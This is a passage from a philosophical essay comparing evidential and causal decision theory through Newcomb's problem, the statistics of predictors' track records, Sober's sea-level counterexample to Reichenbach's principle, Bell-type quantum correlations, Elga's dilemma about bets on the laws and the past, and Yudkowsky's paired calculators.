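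The calculation also assumes that luck is the only alternative to a link. Suppose we initially give one chance in a million to a genuine predictor and one in a thousand to a publicist who discards the misses. Either would produce twenty hits out of twenty. After seeing the record, we should be 99.8% sure that the publicist produced it. A longer list from the same source would not help us tell the two apart, but predictions we recorded ourselves before the games would.

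An evidential decision theorist, however, can act on a link without being convinced that it is real. Suppose a player thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is infallible, and is sure that otherwise it guesses by flipping a coin. After she sees ten correct predictions out of ten, her credence in the link rises to about .00102. Her credence that the closed box is full is therefore about .00102 higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. With a million dollars at stake, that difference is worth $1,023, slightly more than the $1,000 in the open box. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, even though she is 99.9% sure that the predictor is guessing. If her prior had been one in two million, EDT would have recommended taking both. Nobody can estimate a prior that precisely, so when records are short and stakes are high, EDT's advice may depend on a prior that is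 little better than a guess.

### How much data a small correlation needs

A predictor with only a slight edge is harder to identify. A difference of just 5 percentage points is enough to change EDT's advice in the small problem, and 0.1 points is enough with the original stakes.

To measure such a difference, take a group of n one-boxers and a group of n two-boxers and compare the share of each who found the closed box full. When the shares are near 50%, the typical sampling error in the difference between them (its standard error) is √(0.5/n). By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Setting the difference d equal to 1.96 × √(0.5/n) and solving for n gives

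n = 0.5 × (1.96/d)²

For d = .05 this is about 770 players per group, and for d = .001 about 1.9 million. Even with this many players, we will miss a true difference of exactly d half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To detect it 80% of the time, we replace 1.96 with about 2.80, which roughly doubles the number of players.

| Problem | Difference that decides the choice | Players per group for a 50% chance of detection | Players per group for an 80% chance |
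|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $1,000 | 5 points | 770 | 1,570 |
| $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1.9 million | 3.9 million |

EDT does not require statistical significance, since it works with whatever credences the player has. But the table shows roughly how long a record must be to outweigh her prior opinion, and the personality tester's 100 games are far too few. With only fifty players in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 1 point to 39, so the record doesn't settle the choice even in the small problem.

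Very large samples are a problem too, because in big enough datasets "everything is correlated", according to *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*. The essay cites the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found seemingly arbitrary but firmly established correlations in samples of 50,000 and 57,000 people. A study of several million players would probably find some correlation between their choices and the predictions, if only because the predictor had noticed that older players tend to take both boxes. A player who knows her own age would learn nothing about the prediction from that part of the correlation.

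### Quantities that rise together

More data reduce sampling noise, but they do not get rid of correlations between trends. Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause*, used such a correlation to argue that Reichenbach's principle is false. His illustrative figures cover eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
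| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

Both quantities are below average in the first four years and above average in the last four. In a year picked at random, sea level and bread price each have a .5 probability of being high. The probability that both are high is also .5, whereas it would be .25 if they were independent. Sober denied that this was just an unrepresentative sample, since the correlation would persist over a longer period. In his view, sea levels and bread prices rise from separate causes, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated.

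Unrelated series can correlate strongly even without a steady trend. In a *random walk*, each value is the previous value plus a random step. A commenter on *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation* pointed out that two independent random walks often have a correlation coefficient above .8 or below −.8, however long they are. (The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) A walk that has risen tends to stay high for a long time, so a thousand successive readings contain far less independent information than a thousand separate experiments. An ordinary p-value calculation assumes the readings are independent, so it makes the match look much less likely to arise by chance than it is.

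The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Reichenbach's principle by arguing that it is about probabilities, and that the frequencies in Sober's table don't estimate any stable probability. We can use frequencies to estimate probabilities when we draw balls from an urn and no draw affects the next. Sea levels are different, because a high level one year makes a high level the next year very likely.

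A standard precaution is to compare the changes from year to year instead of the levels. In Sober's figures, the correlation coefficient is .99 for the levels and .47 for the changes. Even .47 is weak evidence of a real correlation here. The sea rose by three units in one of the seven intervals and by one unit in the others. Bread prices rose by four units in three of the intervals and by one unit in the others. The coefficient is positive only because the big rise in the sea coincided with a big rise in the price of bread, which would happen three times in seven if we paired the changes at random.

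Another commenter suggested treating each year's level as a separate variable. If history were run many times, sea levels and bread prices might both be higher in year 5 than in year 4 in nearly every run, but the runs with an unusually high sea in year 5 would not tend to have unusually expensive bread that year. With the variables defined this way, there is no correlation for a common cause to explain.

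Not everyone accepts this defence. San Pedro, in a reassessment with the same title as Sober's paper, follows the philosopher Daniel Steel in treating the correlation as genuine. Steel argues that pooling two populations can create a correlation that neither has by itself, and the early and late years are two such populations. San Pedro notes that the event "this is one of the later years" screens off sea levels from bread prices, but admits that it is hard to see how a date could be a cause. He suggests that such correlations come from the way we model the data, and so do not need a causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to show that Sober's case only appears to conflict with the principle, and with attempts to show that the conflict has no practical consequences.

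The encyclopedia also says that its defence may exclude too much. An actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow, so the illnesses in Reichenbach's theatre troupe also form a time series.

The 2026 essay responds to the counterexamples by narrowing the claim to correlations that remain "after you've done the statistics right", and concedes that there is no complete checklist for doing so. The claim would be empty if the absence of a causal link were itself taken as proof that the statistics were wrong. Comparing changes avoids that problem because it doesn't require knowing what caused what.

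A predictor can also benefit from a trend. Suppose that, because of a change in fashion, 10% of players take one box in one decade and 90% in the next. A predictor who knows nothing about individual players predicts one-boxing for a random 10% of them in the first decade and a random 90% in the second. If there are 100 players in each decade, the combined record will on average be the same as in the trait example, with 82% of predictions correct. But within each decade, the predictions and choices are uncorrelated. A player who knows the date should therefore ignore the combined record, and EDT implies the same, whether or not Sober's example refutes Reichenbach's principle.

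### Whether other people's records apply

Dates and ages are easy to take into account, but the way an agent deliberates is harder. Most people in the records have probably never heard of evidential decision theory, so a player who calculates expected utilities may wonder whether their games are evidence about her own.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 games. In 950 of them, the players followed their instincts, and the tester predicted 600 correctly. In the other 50, the players calculated expected utilities, and the tester predicted 25 correctly. The overall success rate is 62.5%, but for players who calculate it is 50%, no better than chance. The smaller group resembles our player more closely, but with only 50 games, the tester's true success rate for such players could easily be anywhere between 36% and 64%. Making the group more like our player also makes it smaller, and a group of people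 exactly like her would contain only her. Statisticians call the difficulty of choosing a comparison group the *reference class* problem.

She cannot dismiss every record just because she thinks differently from the people in it. A drug that has poisoned everyone who took it will poison her too, however carefully she deliberated, because taking it causes the harm. The way she decides could affect whether the tester's record applies to her, since that record depends on how people come to act. But she has to know something about causes to draw this distinction, and EDT was supposed to give them no special role.

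Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes a naive version of EDT from a sophisticated one. The naive version applies the frequencies in a study directly to the agent. The sophisticated version first holds fixed whatever confounds the correlation, such as the smoking gene or the craving that reveals it. Vassend thinks this amounts to imitating causal reasoning. He argues that if evidential theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears. An evidential theorist can reply that facts about causes are evidence like any other. That seems fair, but it means that an agent cannot use the theory to decide which records to trust until she has a view about what produced them.

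Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes testing which correlations an agent should act on by imagining that a random device assigns people to each option. In the smoking case, people assigned to abstain would carry the gene as often as people assigned to smoke, so the correlation disappears and an evidential theorist may smoke. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a seer who knows what the device will do, the correlation remains, and she should take one box. Price admits that the test can fail, since the device might share a hidden cause with the outcome or disturb what it is meant to test. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor penalizes players who choose at random.

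Price expects any halfway realistic predictor to fail this test, and thinks that EDT should then recommend taking both boxes. The test seems too strict, because a psychologist who cannot predict a coin flip may still be good at predicting what people do when they think. Price uses it anyway because he thinks a deliberating agent has a special authority over her own acts. If someone told her what she was about to do, she could do the opposite. So while she deliberates, he argues, she cannot regard her act as correlated with anything she could in principle find out beforehand. This argument is convincing for a prediction she is free to read, but less so for one in a sealed box, because she cannot defy a prediction she has not seen.

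### A strong record and no known mechanism

Price also describes cases where a very strong correlation has no known mechanism. In one, God offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 for correctly calling heads and $50 for correctly calling tails. Going by the coin's chances, heads is the better bet. Then Satan, who has a crystal ball and is telling the truth this time, reveals that when people like the player bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Given this, a bet on heads is worth $1 on average and a bet on tails $49.50.

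Lewis seems committed to betting on tails. He held that our credences should normally match the known chances, but made an exception for people with direct information about the outcome of a chance process. Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's decision theory once the player may also decline to bet. Satan's information then concerns only what happens *if* she bets, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities that depend on the act. CDT would therefore go by the chances alone and recommend heads. It would be strange if the option to decline free money changed which side of the coin to bet on.

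Lewis has a possible reply that Price does not consider. If the player is fairly sure that she will accept the bet, she should already be fairly sure that the coin will land tails, without supposing any particular act. With the payoffs above, CDT recommends tails if she is more than about 34% confident that she will bet. But this reply requires her to have credences about her own choice while she is making it, which Price thinks a deliberating agent cannot have.

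This way out isn't available in another version. The player can take either an opaque box alone or the box and $1,000. At midnight someone will toss a fair coin and put $1,000,000 in the box if the coin lands tails. Satan reveals that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The payoffs and probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, so taking only the box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. Lewis knew about cases involving foreknowledge of chance events but set them aside, saying he had "no firm views" about them. Price objects that this amounts to giving up the debate in some of the cases where the two theories disagree.

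A causal decision theorist can answer that a one-boxer who wins the million would have won it anyway, and so gave up $1,000. Price denies that she would have won it anyway. He suggests that we call an outcome causally dependent on an act whenever the act is evidence for the outcome for a rational agent who is deliberating. On this definition, CDT recommends taking one box. He says a causal theorist can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but should then admit that CDT has exceptions, just as Lewis admitted exceptions to following the chances. Price thinks the theorist cannot keep both the ordinary meaning and CDT without exceptions, unless she can explain why beliefs about causes should guide her choice against such strong evidence.

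Price stipulates that Satan is telling the truth, but a player who had only a record could be much less sure of what was going on. Suppose the coin had matched the players' choices in 99 games out of 100. This would multiply the odds of a 99% match rate, as against luck, by more than 10²⁷, so luck would no longer be a serious possibility. But she would have to consider whether someone was rigging the toss after seeing what each player chose. If so, her choice would influence the outcome, and CDT would recommend taking one box. Even if she were unsure, one box would have the higher causal expected utility if she thought the chance that her choice influenced the coin in this way was more than about 0.1%, and that it otherwise had no effect on the coin.

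So a causal decision theorist who saw this record in real life would probably take one box, and for causal reasons. To take both, she would have to be at least 99.9% sure that her choice did not influence the coin. She could more easily be that sure in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the money is already in the box and any influence would have to run backwards in time.

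## Correlations without a common cause in quantum physics and deterministic worlds

Price's coin is imaginary, but physicists can produce real correlations that are just as dependable and seem to have no ordinary causal explanation.

### Two devices that agree too well and too seldom

In a set-up that the physicist David Mermin described in 1981, a source sends two particles in opposite directions. Each particle enters a device with a three-position switch, and the device shows "yes" or "no". The particles are *entangled*, which means that quantum mechanics describes them with a single joint state. Koberinski and colleagues list three facts about the results:

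- When the two switches are on the same setting, the devices always agree.
- When the switches are on different settings, the devices agree 25% of the time.
- Each device taken alone shows "yes" half the time, whatever its setting.

The devices can be so far apart, and the experimenters can set the switches so late, that a signal from one to the other would have to travel faster than light.

The perfect agreement when the settings are equal suggests a common cause. Perhaps both particles leave the source with the same list of answers, such as "yes on 1, yes on 2, no on 3". There are eight possible lists, and the table below shows what each would produce when the settings differ.

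| Answers on settings 1, 2, 3 | Settings 1 and 2 | Settings 1 and 3 | Settings 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YYY or NNN | agree | agree | agree |
| YYN or NNY | agree | differ | differ |
| YNY or NYN | differ | agree | differ |
| NYY or YNN | differ | differ | agree |

Every row contains at least one "agree", because at least two of three answers must match when there are only two kinds of answer. If the experimenters use the three unequal pairs of settings equally often, the devices should agree at least a third of the time, whatever mixture of lists the source sends out. In 1,200 runs we would expect at least 400 agreements, but the devices agree in about 300. This argument is a simple form of a theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

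Letting the source fix only the probabilities of the answers does not avoid the lists. Suppose that, given the state of the source, device A shows "yes" on setting 1 with probability p and device B does so with probability q. If that state screens off one reading from the other, the devices agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Perfect agreement requires this to equal 1, which happens only when p and q are both 1 or both 0. So an earlier state that screens off the readings must fix every answer in advance, as the lists do.

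The proof needs three assumptions:

- *Outcome independence*: given the earlier state and both settings, one reading tells us nothing more about the other. This is the screening-off condition.
- *Parameter independence*: given the earlier state, a device's reading does not depend on the other device's setting. Otherwise a list could include the instruction "yes on 1, but only if the other switch is on 2".
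- *No conspiracy*: the earlier state is not correlated with the settings. Otherwise, whenever the experimenters were going to choose 1 and 2, the source could send lists with different answers on 1 and 2 three times out of four.

The proof also assumes that each measurement has a single result, which is false in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If each measurement does have a single result, at least one of the other three assumptions is false.

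Some ways of rejecting an assumption still explain the correlations causally. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the choice of setting on one side influences the distant particle, though nobody can know the particles' state precisely enough to send a signal this way. According to *superdeterminism*, the settings and the particles' state share an earlier cause. On a *retrocausal* view, the choice of setting influences the particles' earlier state. Some physicists and philosophers instead accept a lawlike correlation with no causal explanation. Cavalcanti (2016), in *Bell's theorem and the measurement problem*, argues that revising our classical notions of causation would reduce the conflict between quantum theory and relativity.

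Keeping Reichenbach's principle therefore requires accepting something such as faster-than-light influences or a contrived correlation between the switch settings and the particles' states. But even on the non-causal interpretations, the particles come from one source, which is a common cause in the everyday sense. On these interpretations, neither that source nor any other earlier state screens off one measurement result from the other.

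### Cavalcanti's marble boxes

If CDT tells an agent to ignore correlations that do not reflect her causal influence, it might tell her to bet against quantum mechanics. Cavalcanti (2009) uses the example of a game show to argue for this in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*.

Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a red and a green button. Pressing a button releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and each box works only once. In Brisbane, her friend Charlie presses buttons at random on a matching row. The host, Bob, multiplies the two numbers from each matching pair of boxes and averages the products for each combination of colours. He then calculates

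F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

where Alice's colour comes first. If F is above 2.8, Alice wins $1,000,000. If she declines to play, she gets $1,000.

Suppose each box already contains a red and a green marble with fixed numbers. Call Alice's numbers a and a′, and Charlie's b and b′, with the red marble's number first. For one pair of boxes, the formula is a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′). Since b and b′ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. If the button presses are uncorrelated with the numbers, F should average at most 2. With entangled particles in place of marbles, F averages about 2.83, and almost everyone who plays wins.

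Bob explains that the numbers are already in the boxes, and that the boxes' mechanism predicted which buttons people would press. Alice cannot influence the numbers now. Cavalcanti concludes that, under CDT, she should ignore the correlation between her presses and the numbers, expect F to be at most 2, and take the $1,000.

Most physicists find such a conspiracy very implausible, but Cavalcanti thinks a small credence in it is enough. If Alice's credence is ε, her causal expectation of F is at most 2ε + 2.83(1 − ε), which is below 2.83 whenever ε is above zero. Bob can therefore set the winning threshold between the two values. Further games will not reduce ε, because the rival hypotheses all predict the same results.

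This extension has a flaw, because the prize depends on whether F passes the line, not on F's average across hypotheses. If Alice gives the conspiracy 1% credence and the row is long enough, her chance of winning under CDT is about 99%, so she should play for the million. Bob can repair the game by setting the sure payment for not playing at $995,000. Under CDT, playing is worth about $990,000, so Alice should take the payment, although she expects to win if she plays.

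Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, find a different mistake in Cavalcanti's calculation, which treats both people's button presses as acts. Alice does not control Charlie's presses, so for her they are part of the state of the world, and CDT lets her treat them as evidence about the numbers in the boxes. Once she does, the limit of 2 no longer follows.

### Betting on "same" or "different"

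Ahmed and Caulton's own problems need only one agent. They distinguish eight hypotheses about the experiment and argue that CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed statistics on three of them. Each of the three says that a correlation is not causal:

- the correlation between the settings and the particles' earlier state,
- the correlation between the two readings, or
- the correlation between a reading and the distant setting.

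They concede that the conflict does not arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation.

Schwarz's *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)* describes the central bet as it appears in a 2014 book by Ahmed. The bettor sets the switches to 1 and 2, to 1 and 3, or to 2 and 3. She then bets either on "same", which pays $2 if the readings agree, or on "different", which pays $1 if they don't. The readings are known to agree 25% of the time, so the expected payoff is $0.50 for "same" and $0.75 for "different".

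Suppose the particles carry lists that are correlated with her choice of settings but not influenced by it. CDT then tells her to use the same credences in the lists whichever settings she considers. Every list gives agreement on at least one of the three pairs of settings, so her credences in agreement for the three pairs add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. On that pair, "same" is worth at least 67 cents and "different" at most 67 cents, so CDT always permits some bet on "same" and usually prefers one.

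The other two hypotheses do not involve lists. For these, the argument is that CDT should treat causally independent readings as probabilistically independent too. If the readings agree perfectly when the settings are equal, the calculation with p and q then shows that every chance must be 0 or 1, so these hypotheses also end up with lists.

A causal decision theorist could avoid this by being less than certain, for the purposes of choice, that the devices will agree on equal settings. But then she gets a simpler bet wrong, in which both switches are on 3 and a ticket pays $1 if the readings match. If her causal probability of a match is .9, she will refuse to pay 95 cents for the ticket, even though such tickets always win. Ahmed and Caulton adjust the price to extend their argument to anyone who gives any of the three hypotheses some credence.

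### Using dependence that is not causal

Koberinski and colleagues reply that the argument gives the causal decision theorist inconsistent beliefs. Someone who thinks the two readings are correlated without a cause rejects outcome independence, and someone who thinks a reading is correlated with the distant setting rejects parameter independence. But Ahmed and Caulton use both assumptions to calculate the causal decision theorist's expected utilities. An evidential decision theorist who accepted the same constraints would also bet against the evidence. Schwarz makes the same objection and points out that these are the assumptions Bell refuted. If the bettor uses the quantum mechanical chances, CDT also values the bets at $0.50 and $0.75 and recommends "different".

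Ahmed anticipated this objection. He suggests that the chances in CDT should measure how strongly an act promotes an outcome on a particular occasion, and that these chances can vary between occasions without matching long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that Bell's argument already allows for this variation. If the chance of agreement, averaged over the three pairs of different settings, is at least a third in every kind of run, it is at least a third in any mixture of runs, as long as the settings sample the runs fairly.

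Schwarz doubts that any coherent notion of chance measures causal influence. Suppose the experiment has already been run with both switches on 3, and someone then offers a bet on whether the readings matched. Buying the bet has no influence on the readings. If that made the chance of a match given the purchase only one half, the chance given a refusal would also be one half, and so would the overall chance. But the overall chance can't be one half, because the devices are already showing the same answer.

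These replies seem right for the two hypotheses without lists. The conspiracy hypothesis is harder to dismiss. Koberinski and colleagues say that the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem rules out hidden variables of the kind Ahmed and Caulton use. But the experiment has only three settings, and a mixture of lists that varies with the settings in the right way can reproduce all its frequencies. An agent who believes this is happening faces a real Newcomb problem, with the lists in place of the closed box.

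A causal decision theorist could give Lewis's answer about the million dollars, that the winnings were reserved for people who chose irrationally. As Cavalcanti observes, people's bets would then reveal their credences in hypotheses that no experiment can distinguish. This is strange, but if she already accepts losing the million, she has little reason to find it worse than that loss.

The reply about lawlike correlations also changes what "causal" means in the theory's name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CDT as taking the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal "rather than merely evidential". Koberinski and colleagues treat causation only as a stand-in for physical dependence. They note that Gibbard and Harper, who helped found the theory in 1978, did not call it "causal decision theory", a name Lewis coined later.

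One could extend the word "causal" to cover every lawlike connection. Ahmed and Caulton quote the philosopher Federico Laudisa's objection that we would then learn only that "connected events are connected". The wider version of CDT still excludes some correlations, because it considers only whether an outcome's chance depends on the act. By the time the player chooses, the personality tester has already filled the closed box or left it empty. The chance that it is full is then 1 or 0, and taking one box does not change it. So this version of CDT still recommends taking both boxes, even though the choice is evidence about the contents.

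It may give different advice about Price's midnight coin toss. The coin has not landed when the player chooses, so if a law of nature made tails 99% likely for people who take one box, she should apparently take one box. Entanglement provides no such law, because turning one switch leaves the chance of a distant "yes" at 50%. The concession is therefore small in practice, but it gives up the principle that non-causal dependence can never matter to choice.

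An ordinary predictor's track record could not rule out a common cause. Suppose a player lets device A make her choice, with "yes" meaning one box, and the predictor reads device B, with both switches always on 3. The prediction will be right every time, but a shared list with one preset answer on it would explain every match. Likewise, an earlier trait that fixed both the choice and the prediction could produce any table of choices and predictions. Bell's argument works only because the experimenters vary the settings and lists of preset answers could not produce all the resulting rates of agreement, whereas the personality tester's record contains no comparable data.

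### Bets on the past and on the laws

In a deterministic world, the complete state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens at every other time. An agent's act is therefore logically connected to propositions about the distant past. Ahmed uses this connection to construct further problems for CDT, and Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents them in a simplified form.

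A woman who is certain that determinism is true can raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together entail that she keeps it down.

| | Past and laws entail "arm down" | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, the past and the laws did not entail that she would keep it down, so she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did entail this, so she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down. But raising it is $9 better whether or not the past and the laws entail that she keeps it down, and she has no influence on either. If q is her credence that they entail it, CDT values raising her arm at 11q − 1 and keeping it down at 11q − 10. CDT therefore recommends raising her arm, even though she is certain to lose $1 if she does and to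 win $1 if she doesn't.

This perfect correlation is consistent with Reichenbach's principle because yesterday's state is among the causes of what she does today. The case is unusual in that the bet concerns a proposition that is true exactly when she keeps her arm down. Self-knowledge of the kind Eells described cannot remove such a correlation without also settling what she will do.

Ahmed's other bet is about the laws of nature. Suppose a woman is 90% confident in a deterministic theory L and must either assert or deny it. She cares only about saying something true, which is worth 1. Surely she should assert it. Whether that is the right choice under CDT depends on what would have been true if she had acted differently.

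On Lewis's account, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same until a small "miracle", a breach of the actual laws, allowed the different act. Suppose L is true and she asserts it. If she had denied it, L would have been false, so her denial would have been true. Now suppose L is true and she denies it. If she had asserted it, L would again have been false, so her assertion would have been false.

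Let r be her credence that she will assert L, which we can assume is independent of whether L is true. Suppose that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. Asserting L is then worth .9r and denying it .9r + .1. So according to CDT, she should deny L whatever r is.

Some philosophers reject miracles and say that if she had acted otherwise, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. On this view, CDT recommends the right option in both bets. Kment responds with a third bet, with the same payoffs as the bet on the past but about the laws. The first column applies if the laws, whatever they are, combine with yesterday's *actual* state to entail that she keeps her arm down. If the laws would be the same whatever she did, CDT again recommends raising her arm, which loses her a dollar.

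### Elga's dilemma

Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021) proves that this problem does not depend on a particular account of what would have happened. The proof covers EDT, the standard versions of CDT, and any other theory in which an act's value is an average over the possible outcomes on the supposition that the agent performs it.

Let D be a deterministic theory in which the agent has a credence above one half. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She has the same credences in two problems:

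- *Betting on the laws*: raising her hand pays 1 if D is true, and keeping it down pays 1 if D is false.
- *Newcomb on the past*: she receives a large prize M if H is true, whatever she does, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down.

It seems she should raise her hand when betting on the laws. A causal decision theorist will also want her to keep it down in Newcomb on the past, because doing so gains her T whether or not H is true.

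She cannot treat both the laws and the past as independent of her choice. Suppose she is 90% confident in D and holds this credence fixed whichever act she supposes. If she supposes that she raises her hand, H must be true if D is, so her credence in H must be at least .9. If she supposes that she keeps it down, D and H cannot both be true, so her credence in H can be at most .1.

The full proof does not assume that either stays fixed. It assigns a letter to the probability of each combination that is possible on each supposition:

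| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

1. For raising her hand to be better when betting on the laws, a must be greater than d + f.
2. For keeping it down to be better in Newcomb on the past, M(a + b) must be less than Md + T. If this is to hold however large M is compared with T, then a + b can be no greater than d.
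3. So a can be no greater than d. But the first step requires a to be greater than d, which is a contradiction.

A causal decision theorist must therefore give up one of the two verdicts or this way of valuing acts. Elga surveys the options. If the laws merely summarize what happens, perhaps our choices do influence them. Or perhaps the past would have been different if an agent had acted otherwise, and we can tolerate an odd verdict about an agent who cares about the state of the world in 1900. Some decision theories also lack the form the proof assumes, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, though Elga notes a proposed counterexample to it. He thinks each option is viable but has drawbacks, and he does not choose between them.

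### Fusco's shifting credences

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof shows that no single set of credences supports both choices. But an agent's credences about her own act can change as she deliberates, in ways that depend on the prizes. Fusco treats the laws as a very accurate predictor of what the agent will do.

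In her main example, a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it expected her to stay and $15 in Secaucus if it expected her to go. She begins 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor expected this. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which further raises the expected value of staying.

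In a second problem, the prizes are different. The predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is $5 better whatever the prediction was. As she settles on going, she becomes more confident that there is no $20 in her account. She starts both problems with the same credences and makes different choices, but by the time she acts her credences are different too. Fusco thinks the same can be true of the agent in Elga's two problems.

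If the agent faces both of Elga's problems at once, their prizes add up. Suppose a correct bet on the laws pays $k and keeping her hand down pays an extra $1,000. When k is greater than 1,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so CDT need not recommend it. Under Fusco's version of CDT, she may raise her hand if k is 2,000 but must keep it down if k is 100.

This is a sensible way to handle the combined problem, but shifting credences probably do not resolve the original dilemma. In the New Jersey examples, the woman can hold the prediction fixed while she supposes either act, but Elga's agent cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed. If supposing an act never changes the agent's credence in H, then a + b = d, and betting on D is never better than betting against it, however her other credences have shifted. If supposing an act never changes her credence in D, she should raise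 her hand in Newcomb on the past whenever she thinks D more likely than not and M is large enough. Fusco says her defence does not depend on whether the past or the laws would have been different, but it needs an account of supposition that avoids both results.

She compares her answer with the philosopher James Joyce's. He argues that if D is true, one of the two acts was never possible, so the agent had no decision to make and can evaluate her options as if D were false. In the combined problem, the agent would then keep her hand down whatever the value of k. Even an agent who is 90% confident in D would pass up a bet on D that pays a million dollars, which is hard to accept.

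### Kment's hybrid of the two theories

Kment thinks CDT misunderstands why causation matters to choice. Suppose an agent could press a button before 8 p.m. that would cause the world to improve, but Mary will certainly press an equivalent button shortly after 8 p.m., whatever the agent does. Pressing the button would cause something very good, but the agent has no reason to press it, because the world will improve anyway. In Kment's view, an agent needs causal beliefs to know which facts to hold fixed. These are the facts her decision does not affect, including the laws and the whole of the past.

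He adds that she should evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with those facts. When the woman in the bet on the past considers raising her arm, she should assume that the past and the laws allow it. In a deterministic world, they then do not entail "arm down", so she would lose $1. By the same reasoning, she would win $1 by keeping it down.

The result is a hybrid theory in which the agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts she cannot affect determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they do not. Her overall valuation of an act is an average of its EDT and CDT values, weighted by how likely she thinks it is that her act is predetermined.

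This also means that someone who is certain of determinism should follow EDT in Newcomb's problem and take one box. Even a small credence in determinism can favour one-boxing. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is $979,000 better if determinism is true and only $1,000 worse if it is false. Kment acknowledges that his account disagrees with orthodox CDT about some Newcomb problems, and he rejects the general dominance principle behind two-boxing.

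Ahmed's bets alone do not require us to go this far. In the bet on the past, two of the four cells in the payoff table are impossible. No deterministic world contains both a raised arm and a past that, together with the laws, rules it out, so CDT gives weight to outcomes that could not occur. In the personality tester's game, by contrast, the tester knows only some questionnaire answers and is wrong about 40% of players. Some people do take both boxes and find the closed one full. A causal decision theorist who holds the contents fixed and compares the two acts is therefore weighing outcomes that do occur. If determinism and the prediction together ruled out any mistake, those outcomes would be impossible too, and Newcomb's problem would have the same structure as a bet on the past.

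## How two machines running the same computation are correlated

The twin prisoners share both an origin and a way of reasoning, so their case cannot show which of the two makes their choices match. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a pair of machines for which we can separate the two. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI researcher who later helped to develop functional decision theory.)

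One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer at the same moment, so no signal could travel between them in time. Beforehand, an observer checks both machines transistor by transistor and confirms that they work and that each holds the right two numbers, but she doesn't do the multiplication herself. She knows only, from a reliable source, that the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

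She has no reason to favour either number. Her credence that the Mongolian calculator will show 669186 is therefore .5, and she has the same credence about the one on Neptune. Treating the displays as independent would give a credence of .25 that both will show 669186. But she is sure that they will agree, so her credence is .5. The figures in brackets are what independence would require:

| | Neptune shows 669186 | Neptune shows 669168 |
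|---|---|---|
| Mongolia shows 669186 | .5 (.25) | 0 (.25) |
| Mongolia shows 669168 | 0 (.25) | .5 (.25) |

### What inspection leaves over

For someone who hasn't inspected the two calculators, the factory that made both is a common cause. If she knew only that the factory loads the same two numbers into both machines of a pair, she could open one and learn what the other was about to calculate. Once she has opened both, she can learn nothing more from the factory's records. She knows the direct causes of each display, and neither display influences the other. The causal Markov condition therefore implies that the displays should now be independent, but she still expects them to match.

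Yudkowsky contrasts this with a dice game. Someone on Earth rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place, someone rolls another die and adds the result to the number on the slip. The two sums are correlated. Each has a 1 in 36 chance of being 12, but the chance that both are 12 is 1 in 216, six times what it would be if they were independent. Examining everything in place before the last rolls, including the slips, removes this correlation. If the slips show a six, each sum has a 1 in 6 chance of being 12, whatever the other sum is. Examining the calculators, by contrast, leaves their answers perfectly correlated.

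Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable to the causal diagram, which then has these arrows:

- from the factory to the internal state of each calculator
- from each calculator's internal state to its own display
- from the product of 678 and 987 to both displays

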